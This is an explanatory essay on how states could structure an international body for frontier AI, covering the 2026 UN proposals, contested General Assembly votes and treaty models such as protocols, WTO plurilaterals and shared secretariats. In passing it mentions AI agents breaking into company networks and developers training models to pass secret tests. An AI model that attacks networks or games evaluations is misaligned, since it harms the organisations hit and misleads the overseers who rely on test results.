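# Designing an international body for frontier AI with specialised sub-agreements

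## What is being proposed for frontier AI, and how treaty bodies are built

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build these models, which affect people everywhere. In September 2026, leaders of twenty countries and the European Commission asked the members of the United Nations to consider an international institution for frontier AI. A few days later, Singapore's foreign minister suggested a general treaty, but neither proposal included a detailed design.

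States could use such an institution to tell one another about serious incidents, have independent evaluators test models before release, and check how much computing power a developer has used, which gives a rough idea of how capable the resulting model may be. But governments will not take up all of these tasks together. Telling others about an incident is a fairly small concession, while letting foreign inspectors into a data centre is a much larger one, and fewer governments will agree to it. Anyone drafting the texts therefore has to decide whether states need one institution or several if they agree on different AI matters at different speeds and in different groups.

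With one institution, governments have only one staff and budget to argue over, and the people who handle incidents work near the people who test models. Having several institutions lets each group of states act when it is ready and pay only for what it has joined. Many designs fall between these two, and understanding them requires knowing the parts.

### The parts of a treaty body

A treaty body, in the sense used here, is the institution that states build around a treaty. (Human rights lawyers use the phrase more narrowly, for committees of experts.)

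The top-level agreement is a general treaty, often a framework convention, in which states settle aims, principles and institutions and leave the detailed duties to later agreements. The UN climate convention is the usual example, and *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) uses it to explain the idea. The parent body is the institution that states create through the general treaty. A sub-agreement is a narrower agreement linked to that treaty, with its own obligations and often its own membership. One kind is a protocol, which states adopt under a framework convention and ratify separately.

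A treaty's governing body, often called a conference of the parties, is the meeting of member states that makes decisions under the treaty. It typically meets every year or two to adopt a work programme and approve the budget. Between meetings, a permanent staff called the secretariat serves the governing body and carries out its programme by preparing documents, collecting national reports and organising the next meeting. States can give closely related treaties a joint secretariat, in which one staff under one head serves several treaties that remain legally separate. Alternatively, they can use shared services, where separate secretariats have finance, recruitment, IT or meeting support in common.

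A body can employ its own staff and lease its own offices only if it has legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and duties in its own name, for example by making contracts, owning property or bringing claims. Otherwise it relies on a host institution, an existing organisation that houses the secretariat and employs its staff under the host's rules.

The budget comes from assessed contributions, which members owe under an agreed scale, and voluntary contributions. A host institution usually keeps the money in a trust fund, which it accounts for separately and may spend only on stated purposes. It takes a percentage from the fund, called the programme support charge, to cover its own administrative costs.

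### An invented example

Suppose that 60 states join a parent convention on frontier AI and conclude three sub-agreements under it. Everything in this table is invented.

| Agreement (invented) | Parties | What the parties would do |
|---|---|---|
| Parent convention | 60 | Agree on aims and definitions, meet regularly, adopt a common budget |
| Incident reporting | 60 | Report serious AI incidents within a fixed time, so that the secretariat can warn the others |
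| Model evaluation | 40 | Require developers to submit frontier models for testing before release, and accept one another's results |
| Compute verification | 15 | Declare large data centres and let inspectors check the declarations |

Every party to a sub-agreement is also a party to the convention. So 20 parties to the convention are not in the sub-agreement on model evaluation, and 45 are not in the one on compute verification.

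The first problem is who should control and fund the compute inspectors. If all 60 states vote on the inspectors' budget, the 45 that have accepted no inspections can outvote the 15 that have. If only the 15 vote but all 60 pay, 45 governments fund staff they do not direct. The 15 could avoid both problems by setting up their own office, but they would then bear its full cost, including administration such as payroll. An inspector who found an incident in a data centre would also work for a different organisation from the one that collects incident reports. Drafters can ease each of these problems, but doing so usually makes another slightly worse.

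### The calls of autumn 2026

The most specific of the recent proposals is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which Alexander Stubb, the President of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the Prime Minister of Norway, launched on 21 September. It first asks companies for transparent safety protocols, mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by people with enough access to judge the risks. It then asks governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and ensure that countries in all regions have access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation.

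The leaders' third request is for UN members to "build on existing international mechanisms and explore creating an international institution". The institution should be "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

The three invented sub-agreements above correspond roughly to these requests, although the leaders do not specify what an institution would verify, and computing power is only one possibility. The declaration's key verb is "explore", which press accounts have tended to overstate. Garekar describes the declaration as a call for binding international government oversight, but the word "binding" does not appear in the text. The Hindustan Times describes it more accurately. The statement does not create an agency, name thresholds or set up a testing regime, all of which governments would have to negotiate.

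The list that Stubb's office published on 21 September has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission. The countries are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed as President of the Commission. Other leaders can still add their names. The Hindustan Times pointed out that the United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, welcomed the initiative.

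Five days later Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that states should explore all options, including "the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". He added that the world might need an institution to do for AI what the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) do in their fields. He thought that it was too late to call for a halt, given the rivalry of the superpowers and the money involved, and that any lasting arrangement had to give every state a stake, including those without advanced models. The Turkish president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, also called for a common legal framework in his address.

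Balakrishnan's two suggestions do not obviously belong together. The ITU and the IAEA are full organisations with large staffs, whereas a framework convention can operate with a small secretariat hosted by another organisation. A government could want both, but they would cost quite different amounts.

The Paris call for AI safety and security followed on 9 November. According to BetaKit, a Canadian technology news outlet, it was signed by six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings, and shut systems down when things go wrong. The signatories also agreed to disclose the capabilities, limits and risks of frontier models and to follow common technical standards. The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta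 did not sign. It is unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

None of this settles who would staff an institution, whether it could sign contracts in its own name, or who would fund it. The Finnish-Norwegian text contains nothing about a secretariat, legal personality or funding. In Garekar's account of the speech, Balakrishnan named only a form of treaty and two agencies to learn from. The Paris signatories made promises about conduct, and BetaKit mentions no new institution among those promises.

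Questions of structure arise even in a commentary that puts the body's aim first. Writing in IPS Journal, a former OECD official urges governments to begin with what the body must do and then give it the expertise and budget to do it, as they did when they quickly founded the International Energy Agency after the oil shocks of the 1970s. The body would need independent technical staff, like those who prepare country assessments under the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention. States approve those assessments by consensus minus one, so a single government cannot block a finding. It is also unclear who would represent each country. The commentary argues that the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision works because its members do much the same job at home, whereas few countries even have an AI ministry. In the invented example, a government might well send a cyber agency to the incident meetings, a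 standards office to the evaluation meetings and someone from defence or trade to the compute meetings.

### What the UN already has

Two international mechanisms are obvious candidates to build on. The UN General Assembly set up both by consensus on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325, as Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

The first is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. According to the Global Solutions Initiative, its 40 experts serve three-year terms and must declare any conflicts of interest. They choose their own co-chairs, with both developed and developing countries represented. Each year they write an assessment of existing research, with shorter thematic briefs where needed. This work is useful, but it does not involve testing AI models.

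The second is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments, companies, academics and civil society meet for two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026), the Panel released its preliminary report there and Guterres announced several initiatives, including a Global Fund for AI. He is about to leave office, so the follow-up falls to his successor. The next session is due in New York in 2027.

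Neither mechanism is a treaty body, and no state is a party to them or owes them a report. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* reports that the resolution encourages states to help participants from developing countries with travel costs through voluntary contributions. It adds that the Assembly may decide whether the arrangements continue at its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. A drafter who builds on these mechanisms gets a scientific panel and an annual meeting, but would have to find inspectors, testing rules and a membership with duties elsewhere.

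The consensus of 2025 did not last. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the Panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, as Newsday reported. Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained because it suspected that an expert nominated by Russia had a conflict of interest, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

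### The divided vote of November

A much closer vote took place in the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and financial questions. On 24 November the committee voted 79 to 57 to approve a Russian draft resolution supporting the Panel and the Dialogue. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft, and Brazil, India and China voted for it, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026).

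Reports differ on the number of abstentions, though the difference does not change the result. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* and other Russian accounts give 42, relying largely on the Russian mission and its deputy head, Dmitry Chumakov. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47, citing the UN's press release of 25 November. The higher figure is better sourced, and it brings the total to 183 votes, close to the totals for two other drafts that day. It could still be an error, since one of those drafts, on trade, also drew 47 abstentions.

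After a committee approves a draft, the Assembly must still adopt it. The plenary was due to take up this draft in December, and *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026), written on 2 December, describes only the committee's approval.

Opposition to a UN role in AI does not fully explain the 57 votes against the draft. The draft would affirm the UN's central role in discussing AI, but its sponsors also included technology transfer and digital sovereignty, as RAPSI's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026) describes. By Chumakov's own account, critics had accused Russia of opening a parallel negotiation. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Norway voted against the draft two months after its prime minister had launched the call for a new institution. Mexico voted in favour but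 asked states to respect the mandates that the Assembly had already given the two mechanisms.

Zambia's abstention may matter most to a designer, because two days of meetings a year had already created a funding problem. Its delegation pointed out that nobody had secured the resources for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the second Dialogue.

### Where the main governments stand

The United States opposes giving the UN this role. Its delegate Lauren Lovelace called the Scientific Panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate" in February. At the Security Council in September, the United States rejected global governance of AI and handing responsibility to international organisations, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), and President Trump told the UN that the country was well ahead of everyone else in AI and meant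 to stay there. In November, the United States objected that the Russian draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. This opposition does not rule out talks in other settings, and Washington was exploring a dialogue with Beijing during the same weeks.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council, "You cannot govern a technology you do not understand," according to IPS Journal. This is a reasonable objection, but it is stronger against some agreements than others. A government can report that an AI agent broke into a company's network without a settled explanation of why it did so. Convening states when a model crosses a capability threshold is harder, because someone must first define the threshold and find a way to measure it.

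China publicly supports limits and cooperation through the UN. At the same Security Council meeting, its ambassador, Fu Cong, said that the opposing position served certain major powers' attempt to keep their technological lead through monopoly. China voted for the Panel's members and for the Russian draft, and it wants the Panel to treat capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack expertise and equipment, as a core issue. Mills reports that in October China also issued a "Xiong'an Vision" in favour of UN-centred rules and open-source cooperation. A small AI news site is weak evidence for this, but the document would be consistent with China's other statements. China also has a project outside the UN, the World AI Cooperation Organization, for which states have already signed an agreement. Despite its support for UN-centred rules, China has not so far backed the Finnish-Norwegian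 list.

Many developing countries share the concern about who gets a seat. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China in August 2025, wanted developing countries fully included in shaping AI governance, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Mills cites a finding by the UN's advisory body on AI that 118 of the 193 member states had no part in seven major governance initiatives.

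The Europeans want international oversight and have firm views on its form. The European Union welcomed the 2025 resolution and has since insisted on the Panel's scientific independence. Von der Leyen and the leaders of eight EU members were on the September list. France was not, but it signed in Paris. In November Ireland, speaking for the Union, objected that the Russian draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before substantive discussions there had begun. Britain was on neither list. It wants the Panel to be independent and rigorous, and it saw the November vote as proof that the Russian text lacked consensus.

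These positions matter most for the narrowest agreement, the hypothetical compute treaty, because its inspectors would have little to inspect if neither the United States nor China were among its 15 parties. The 60 parties to the incident agreement could still learn a fair amount from one another, because AI agents can attack companies and public offices in any country. If all three agreements had to start together, incident reporting would be delayed until inspections could begin, possibly for a very long time. That is a reason to let states join the agreements separately, whatever they decide about the staff.

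## Choosing the legal form of the sub-agreements

If states are to join the sub-agreements separately, drafters need a legal form that allows it. Existing treaties offer five main models, which differ in who may join, who makes decisions once the agreement is in force, and how the parties can amend it. Amendment matters more for AI than for most subjects, because a rule that specifies an amount of computing power or a type of test can go out of date before enough governments have ratified it.

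### Protocols under a framework convention

Under Article 17 of the UN climate convention, the conference of the parties may adopt a protocol at any ordinary session if the secretariat has sent governments the text at least six months earlier. Only parties to the convention may join the protocol, and only parties to the protocol may take decisions under it.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set emission limits for industrialised countries, shows where those decisions are made. Under its Article 13, the convention's conference also serves as the meeting of the protocol's parties. Governments that have joined only the convention may attend as observers but cannot take part in decisions. If one of them holds a seat on the bureau, the small group that runs the conference, the protocol's parties elect a replacement for protocol business. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified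 it, so its delegates could attend only as observers.

Formal votes are rare in either meeting. The climate parties have never agreed on a general voting rule, so they decide almost everything by consensus. One determined government can therefore hold up a new protocol it does not intend to join.

Amending a protocol can take years. Under Article 20 of the Kyoto Protocol, the parties may adopt an amendment by a three-quarters majority if they cannot reach consensus, but it takes effect only after three-quarters of them have ratified it, and then only for those that have. The parties adopted new emission targets for 2013 to 2020 in December 2012, but the amendment did not enter into force until 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered. Under the same rule, 30 of the 40 parties to the invented agreement on model evaluation would have to ratify a new testing threshold before it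 applied to any of them.

*Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, a chapter by Villalobos and Maas of the Institute for Law & AI, notes that most protocols are closed to states outside the parent convention, but that some conventions have implementing agreements open to these states, as the migratory species treaties do. This exception could be important for AI because a government that objects to a UN convention on principle might still want to take part in checks on its rivals' data centres, which a closed protocol would prevent.

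### Partial agreements in the Council of Europe

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. When some of its members want to pursue an activity that the others do not, they can set up a partial agreement under a 1993 resolution. The Committee of Ministers, where every member has a seat, first authorises the activity. The interested states alone then adopt the agreement's statute, and they control its budget and working methods. An "enlarged" partial agreement also admits states from outside the organisation. The Group of States against Corruption, whose members review one another's anti-corruption laws, began this way in 1999, and the United States joined the following year.

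A partial agreement is an activity of the organisation, not a treaty, so states generally don't have to ratify it, and its members can usually change the statute with another resolution. This form could suit states that want to test AI models jointly or train one another's evaluators. It suits inspections less well, because a government will probably need a law to let foreign officials into a company's data centre, and its parliament will want to see a treaty before passing it.

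### Plurilateral agreements in the World Trade Organization

At the World Trade Organization (WTO), an agreement among only some of the members is called a plurilateral agreement. The *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* places these agreements in Annex 4, and they create rights and duties only for the members that accept them. Their parties write their own rules on decisions, amendments and new members. Their committees work inside the WTO and keep its General Council, which represents the whole membership, informed.

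Once an agreement is inside the WTO, its participants have a good deal of freedom, but getting it in is harder. The WTO's Ministerial Conference may add an agreement to Annex 4 "exclusively by consensus", which means that no member present formally objects. Members may vote on most other questions when consensus fails, but not on this one. The WTO's founding agreement does not impose the same condition on removing an agreement from the annex.

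On 28 March 2026, India alone appears to have used this rule to block a WTO agreement that around 130 members supported, as Kanth (2026) reported in *Trade* from the ministerial conference in Yaoundé. According to IISD's *The World Trade Organization Investment Facilitation Agreement in the Run-Up to the 14th Ministerial Conference*, 70 members began work on the agreement in 2017 to make foreign investment easier. They finished the text in November 2023, and by February 2026 the group had grown to 128 of the WTO's 166 members.

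The agreement would not have bound India, but India's commerce minister, Piyush Goyal, said that incorporating it risked "eroding the functional limits of the WTO", according to Business Standard's *India opposes China-led investment pact's inclusion in WTO framework* (2026). He wanted members to settle general safeguards for plurilateral agreements before admitting any of them. Lowy Institute's *What is India's game at the WTO?* (2026) suggests that India may instead have wanted leverage in other disputes. The motive does not matter to a designer, because the rule gives an outsider the same power either way.

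The supporters went ahead anyway, with 129 participants declaring on 29 March that they would start to implement the agreement and keep pressing for its incorporation, as China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, reported in *Members Participating in the Investment Facilitation for Development Agreement Issue Joint Ministerial Declaration*. They needed no permission to start implementing it. Naidu (2026) explains in *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO*, an analysis for the South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, that members can conclude and run a plurilateral agreement outside the WTO without amending anything.

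However, an agreement outside the organisation may lose the use of the organisation's staff. A separate agreement on electronic commerce, with 67 participants, is also blocked. The WTO's director-general agreed to act as its depositary, the official who keeps the original text and records which governments have accepted it. At a meeting on 5 and 6 October, the United States argued that she had no authority to act as depositary for an agreement the members had not admitted, and the European Union disagreed, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026). Governments could also dispute who employs the inspectors for an AI agreement.

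WTO members now find the rule almost impossible to change. Argentina has proposed that an agreement with enough support should enter the annex unless an objector gives written reasons and proves that a vital national interest is at stake. Naidu shows that this proposal would require an amendment that every member accepts, including those who value the veto. Three-quarters of the members can adopt an official interpretation of the founding agreement, but they may not use that power to bypass the amendment rules.

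India's position may be softening slightly. In September it circulated principles for the safeguards it wants, although experts disagree about whether its position has changed, according to Trade β Blog's *India proposes guardrails for plurilaterals* (2026). Even if it has, members would still have to turn the principles into safeguards, which could take a long time.

The drafters of an AI convention can avoid this problem by writing the admission rule at the start. They could, for example, let any ten parties open a sub-agreement and require the secretariat to serve it unless two-thirds of the governing body objects. They would still need to address India's worry that a small group could use the convention's name and staff to write rules that everyone else later has to follow in practice. Developing countries already fear this about AI, and a right to attend the negotiations and join later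 on equal terms would partly address their concern.

### A separate treaty that uses an existing agency

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 has no secretariat. Under its Article III, each party without nuclear weapons must accept inspections by the IAEA, on terms set out in its agreement with the agency. The IAEA was already eleven years old when the treaty opened for signature, so the parties got trained inspectors without building an organisation.

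In return, they gave up some control. The treaty's parties hold a review conference every five years, but the agency's 35-seat Board of Governors supervises the inspections. Any member of the agency can serve on the board, even if it has not joined the treaty. India never joined the treaty but has sat on the board since the agency began. The hypothetical compute agreement would face the same difficulty if its 15 parties gave the inspections to a body that all 60 states controlled.

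An amendment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty needs the approval of a majority of the parties, including all the nuclear-armed parties and every party then on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The treaty has never been amended. When governments wanted stronger inspections in the 1990s, the board approved a model agreement that gave the agency wider powers, and each state could then conclude its own version with the agency. This avoided a deadlock over the treaty, but the wider powers apply only in states that have agreed to them.

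For AI, the main obstacle is that no existing agency has inspectors who know how to check a frontier data centre. An agency with inspection experience could hire and train them, but the parties would lose much of the time this form saved in the nuclear case.

### Technical annexes with a simplified amendment procedure

Drafters can attach a technical annex to any kind of treaty. The treaty contains the duty, and the annex contains the details most likely to change, which the parties may revise without a new round of ratifications. The same states join and vote as under the main treaty, unless the drafters provide otherwise.

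Under Article 21 of the Kyoto Protocol, a party can opt out of a change to an ordinary annex by rejecting it in writing. The change takes effect for all other parties six months after the official notice. The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, instead lets a majority bind every party to faster cuts in chemicals already on its lists. The parties first try for consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided that it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The faster schedule binds all parties after six months. Adding a new chemical, however, requires a full amendment with ratifications.

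Governments accept these procedures only for matters they regard as technical. The Kyoto Protocol's emission targets were also in an annex, but the drafters excluded that annex from the quick procedure and required the written consent of any country whose target would change. An AI treaty would raise the same problem, because the amount of computing power that triggers an inspection looks like a technical detail but determines whose data centres the inspectors visit.

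### Villalobos and Maas on a framework convention for AI

The Council of Europe opened a framework convention on AI for signature in September 2024, as an ordinary treaty rather than a partial agreement. Villalobos and Maas do not think it meets the need. It has exceptions for private actors, national security, national defence and work on a system before deployment, and further states can join only if all the parties consent. They also doubt that many governments will want to join a treaty they did little to write. Brazil stayed out of the Council's cybercrime convention until 2022, and India has not joined it, partly for that reason.

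The convention they have in mind would be open to all states. Without one, they expect governments to end up with rival treaties, one led by the United States and its allies on model safety and another, perhaps led by China, on sharing the benefits of AI. A single convention could set general duties on both subjects and leave the details to protocols. Governments would also know that they would be included in later negotiations, since the others could not choose new partners for each issue.

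States' positions in autumn 2026 only partly fit this forecast, since the call for a safety institution came mostly from European and middle-sized states and not from the United States. A convention might still bring those states and China together, but vague wording seems less likely to win over the United States, which objects to the UN's role itself.

Villalobos and Maas's second argument is that a convention with later protocols lets states set a direction now and write precise rules when they understand more. Early in the life of a technology, governments know too little about its effects to regulate it well, and by the time they know enough, the technology is hard to change (the Collingridge dilemma). A detailed treaty written in haste could tie states to poor rules for decades, because treaties are so hard to amend. This argument is weaker if the detailed treaty has a good technical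 annex, which gives some of the same flexibility without a second treaty.

One objection to adding agreements to a framework convention is delay. The Kyoto Protocol entered into force 11 years after the climate convention did, and the Paris Agreement 22 years after. The two protocols to the Convention on Biological Diversity took 10 and 21 years. Only the Montreal Protocol was quick, entering into force four months after its parent convention.

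These intervals make the framework convention look slower than it is. The 22 years before Paris include the whole negotiation of Kyoto and most of its working life. Kyoto was adopted less than four years after the climate convention took effect. Governments then took another seven years to bring it into force, but a treaty with no parent convention would have needed ratifications too. A more serious problem, which Villalobos and Maas take from the international lawyer Nele Matz-Lück, is that states often choose a framework convention because they are deadlocked, and the deadlock remains when they negotiate the protocol.

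The other main objection is that governments could ratify a convention full of general aims, stay out of every protocol, and claim to have dealt with the problem. Some might do no more than the convention requires. Villalobos and Maas accept that such a treaty could give an illusion of regulation and crowd out something better. They contrast framework conventions with treaties on weapons of mass destruction, which usually contain specific duties and stronger means of checking compliance. Their first reply is that regular meetings and national contact points can gradually add detail to a vague text, and that leaving large parts of AI unregulated would arguably be worse.

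That reply is only partly convincing, because governments can hold meetings for decades without agreeing on much. Villalobos and Maas also offer a better answer, a hybrid convention with detailed duties where states already agree and general ones elsewhere. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste took this approach. Its main text set detailed rules on transport and left liability for a protocol. Villalobos and Maas would add a basic verification system that the governing body could develop without waiting for a protocol. They would also list the protocols that states must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines, and make some benefits or market access depend on compliance.

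The charge of emptiness applies to the hybrid too unless states agree on something specific. Villalobos and Maas suggest "red lines", including a ban on highly advanced systems that could plan over long periods. The votes and declarations of 2026 show no sign of agreement on such a ban, and a duty to report serious incidents is more realistic. Deadlines would help a little by obliging governments to negotiate, but they cannot make a parliament ratify the result. Economic benefits could help more. Villalobos and Maas cite research which found that treaties worked better when they came with economic incentives. It would be hard, however, to find benefits that the leading AI powers need from other states.

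A different objection is that governments should not seek a single overall structure. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts several overlapping institutions with different members and no central authority. The paper argues that AI involves too many tasks for one body, that some tasks are feasible only among a few like-minded or technically capable states, and that treaties will be impossible on many AI issues in the short and medium term. Non-binding declarations would come first. The paper also concedes that such a system can leave gaps, duplicate work, and let states choose whichever body suits them.

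Separate sub-agreements already allow the different memberships that Carnegie wants. A parent convention would add common definitions and a regular meeting, which should reduce the gaps. It would be worth having if agreements that are ready first do not have to wait for it. A Carnegie-style start, with voluntary reporting among willing governments, could also show which duties states will carry out before anyone writes them into a treaty.

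### Deciding what goes where

A drafter can sort each subject by asking four questions in this order.

1. Would every state that joins the parent convention accept this duty? If so, it can go in the convention itself, which saves a treaty and a round of ratifications. If not, it needs a sub-agreement in which only the participants decide.
2. Is there a government whose participation is essential, and which might refuse to join the parent convention? If so, the sub-agreement should be open to outsiders.
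3. Will the work produce information that the participants cannot share with the other parties? A few sensitive documents need only confidentiality rules. If most of the work is sensitive, the participants need closed meetings and control over who sees the files.
4. Which details will change faster than parliaments can ratify? These belong in an annex, and the drafters must decide whether a party may opt out of a change.

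The table applies the questions to the invented example, and the parties and rules in it are also invented.

| Sub-agreement (invented) | Suggested form | Who decides | What goes in the annex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | A chapter of the parent convention | All 60 parties | Types of incident, deadlines, reporting form |
| Model evaluation | A protocol for parties to the convention | The 40 participants, with the other 20 as observers | Which models need testing, accepted tests |
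| Compute verification | A protocol open to outsiders, or a separate treaty | The 15 participants, in closed meetings | Size of data centre to declare, inspection methods |

Incident reporting has the same 60 parties as the convention, so a separate agreement would add little. Putting the reporting duty in the convention would also give the convention a specific obligation from the first day, which is the best defence against the criticism that it has no substance. The secretariat would have to restrict access to reports describing weaknesses that an attacker could use, but that does not require a separate membership. The drafters might still prefer a separate agreement if they expected many more states to join a convention without a reporting duty. They might also need one if the convention were finished before governments had agreed on what counts as an incident.

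Model evaluation needs its own membership because 20 of the convention's parties do not accept the evaluation duty. The Kyoto Protocol's arrangement works well here, because the 40 parties that accept the duty can meet alongside the full conference, and the other 20 can see how the system works before deciding whether to join. The test questions must stay secret, or developers could train their models to pass, but the rules and most of the results can be public.

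The annex is more difficult, because the 40 parties promise to accept one another's test results. If they added a test for a newly discovered danger and five governments opted out, the other 35 would have to accept results from laboratories that had not run the test. The parties could adopt the Montreal rule, under which a large majority binds everyone. If governments refuse that, the protocol could let a party opt out and release the others from accepting its results until it adopts the new test. The second rule is easier to negotiate, and it still gives the five governments a reason to adopt the test.

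The answers to almost all of these questions are different for compute verification. Only 15 states accept inspections, and the inspectors would see commercial secrets and perhaps military ones, so observers from the other 45 states would be a problem. This sub-agreement could use the Kyoto rule on who decides but would need a different rule on who may attend.

The choice between a protocol and a separate treaty depends mainly on whether the United States and China join the parent convention. If both join, an ordinary protocol with closed meetings is enough, and the 15 can use the common definitions and the main secretariat for routine work. If either stays out, the agreement has to be open to countries outside the convention. An open protocol would allow this in principle, but a government that objects to the UN may not want to sign anything called a protocol to a UN convention. It would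 find a separate treaty with its own name easier to accept, and the treaty's governing body could still arrange to share incident reports with the convention's.

The 15 governments would probably insist on consensus for any change to the size at which they must declare a data centre, since each change exposes particular sites to inspection. Consensus is possible among so few parties, but it would let one government keep an outdated threshold in place while developers learned to train powerful models in smaller centres. The drafters could reduce that risk by agreeing in advance on a formula that adjusts the threshold automatically, for example by lowering it as chips and training methods become more efficient. A government would then need consensus to stop a change.

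## Deciding whether secretariats stay separate, share services or merge

The 15 governments in the hypothetical compute agreement could keep every decision to themselves and still have the parent body's staff do the work. The legal form determines only who votes, so drafters must decide separately who employs the inspectors, who chooses their head, and who may read their files.

There are roughly six degrees of integration to choose from. The table shows what the members of a sub-agreement usually control under each, although a few clauses in the founding text can change this.

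| Option | Work programme | Head of staff | Budget | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent secretariats | Own members | Own members choose | Own members | Own rules and systems |
| Separate secretariats in one building | Own members | Own members choose | Own members, with shared rent | Own rules and systems |
| Shared services | Own members | Own members choose | Own members, who also pay for the services | Own rules, but outside IT staff may run the systems |
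| One head over separate teams | Own members | Shared choice | Own members, from the joint head's draft | Each team keeps its files, but the head can see them all |
| Joint secretariat | Own members, though staff time is shared | Shared choice | Own members approve their share | Common systems, with limits only if the members write them |
| Full absorption | Parent's governing body, unless the members keep their own | Parent body | Parent's governing body | Parent's rules |

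### Offices that stay separate

Most regional and global environmental treaties have their own secretariat, conference and scientific bodies, as Wehrli noted in the 2012 brief *Clustering Assessment*. Members of such a treaty have full control, but they pay for a whole office, however small.

Moving several offices into one building leaves all of these controls in place and makes it easier for staff to work together. Existing secretariats rarely do this because, as von Moltke (2001) explained in *On Clustering International Environmental Agreements*, governments compete to host them, spend money to attract them, and then do not want to lose them. No government hosts an AI treaty office yet, so the drafters could still name one city for all the agreements.

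The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) provides shared services to the secretariats of 15 environmental agreements, each with its own governance, according to the UN Joint Inspection Unit. The main risk of sharing services is dependence on the provider, since a slow personnel office can delay an inspection as much as a hostile vote can. At a 2026 briefing on reform, a UN speaker argued that common finance, personnel and IT services would save money and make support better and faster. That claim comes from the people promoting the reform, so a small inspectorate should ask for a written commitment, such as a maximum time for filling a post.

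### Two agencies with the same employer

The International Energy Agency (IEA) and the Nuclear Energy Agency both use staff who belong to the secretariat of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. But the two agencies' members control quite different things.

Sixteen of the OECD's 24 members founded the IEA in November 1974. France stayed out to avoid provoking the oil producers, according to The Press' *New oil agency created* (1974). OECD decisions normally need every member's agreement, so the founders depended on the members outside the agency not to block its creation. France, Finland and Greece abstained.

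The International Energy Agency is part of the OECD, but its own members control its work. The OECD's *Decision of the Council Establishing an International Energy Agency of the Organisation* (1974) gives control of the agency's programme to a Governing Board made up only of those members. The Board also appoints the Executive Director, on the proposal or with the agreement of the OECD's Secretary-General. Staff report to the agency's own bodies when they work on its programme.

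The agency has a clever budget rule. The OECD Council formally adopts the agency's budget as part of the OECD's own, but only the agency members that supported it in the Governing Board have to agree. Two or more members may also run a special activity that the others do not want, and they divide its costs among themselves. The decision has no rule on who may see the information the agency collects, so an AI agreement would have to add one.

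The members of the Nuclear Energy Agency have less control. Under the statute of the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (1995), its Steering Committee works under the authority of the OECD Council, needs the Council's approval for its budget and has no right to choose the head of staff. Groups of members can start joint projects at their own cost even if other members object. Countries that pay nothing towards certain special expenses must abstain when the Council approves those expenses.

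The compute agreement could copy the IEA's clauses almost directly. Its 15 parties would appoint the chief inspector and adopt the inspection budget, while the parent body employed the inspectors and ran their payroll. If the agreement instead followed the Nuclear Energy Agency's ordinary budget rule, the other 45 states would also have a say in the inspection budget. The parent body would employ the inspectors either way, which suggests that drafters should worry more about who approves the budget and appoints the head than about who employs the staff.

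### One head, then one staff

The Basel, Rotterdam and Stockholm conventions, three treaties on chemicals and waste, show how sharing a head can lead to merging secretariats. In February 2010 their conferences met together in Bali and adopted identical decisions on joint services and joint management. In December 2011 the new joint head proposed a single secretariat for all three, to take shape during 2012. Wehrli credits the earlier steps with lower costs and better coordination, but she wrote before anyone could measure the effects of the full merger.

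Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that many governments had feared a common secretariat would neglect narrower subjects such as non-chemical waste, while others wanted a joint head to save money. A joint head has an interest in merging the staff, because a single team is easier to manage. Governments that want to go no further than a joint head should therefore require the consent of each governing body before anyone merges the teams.

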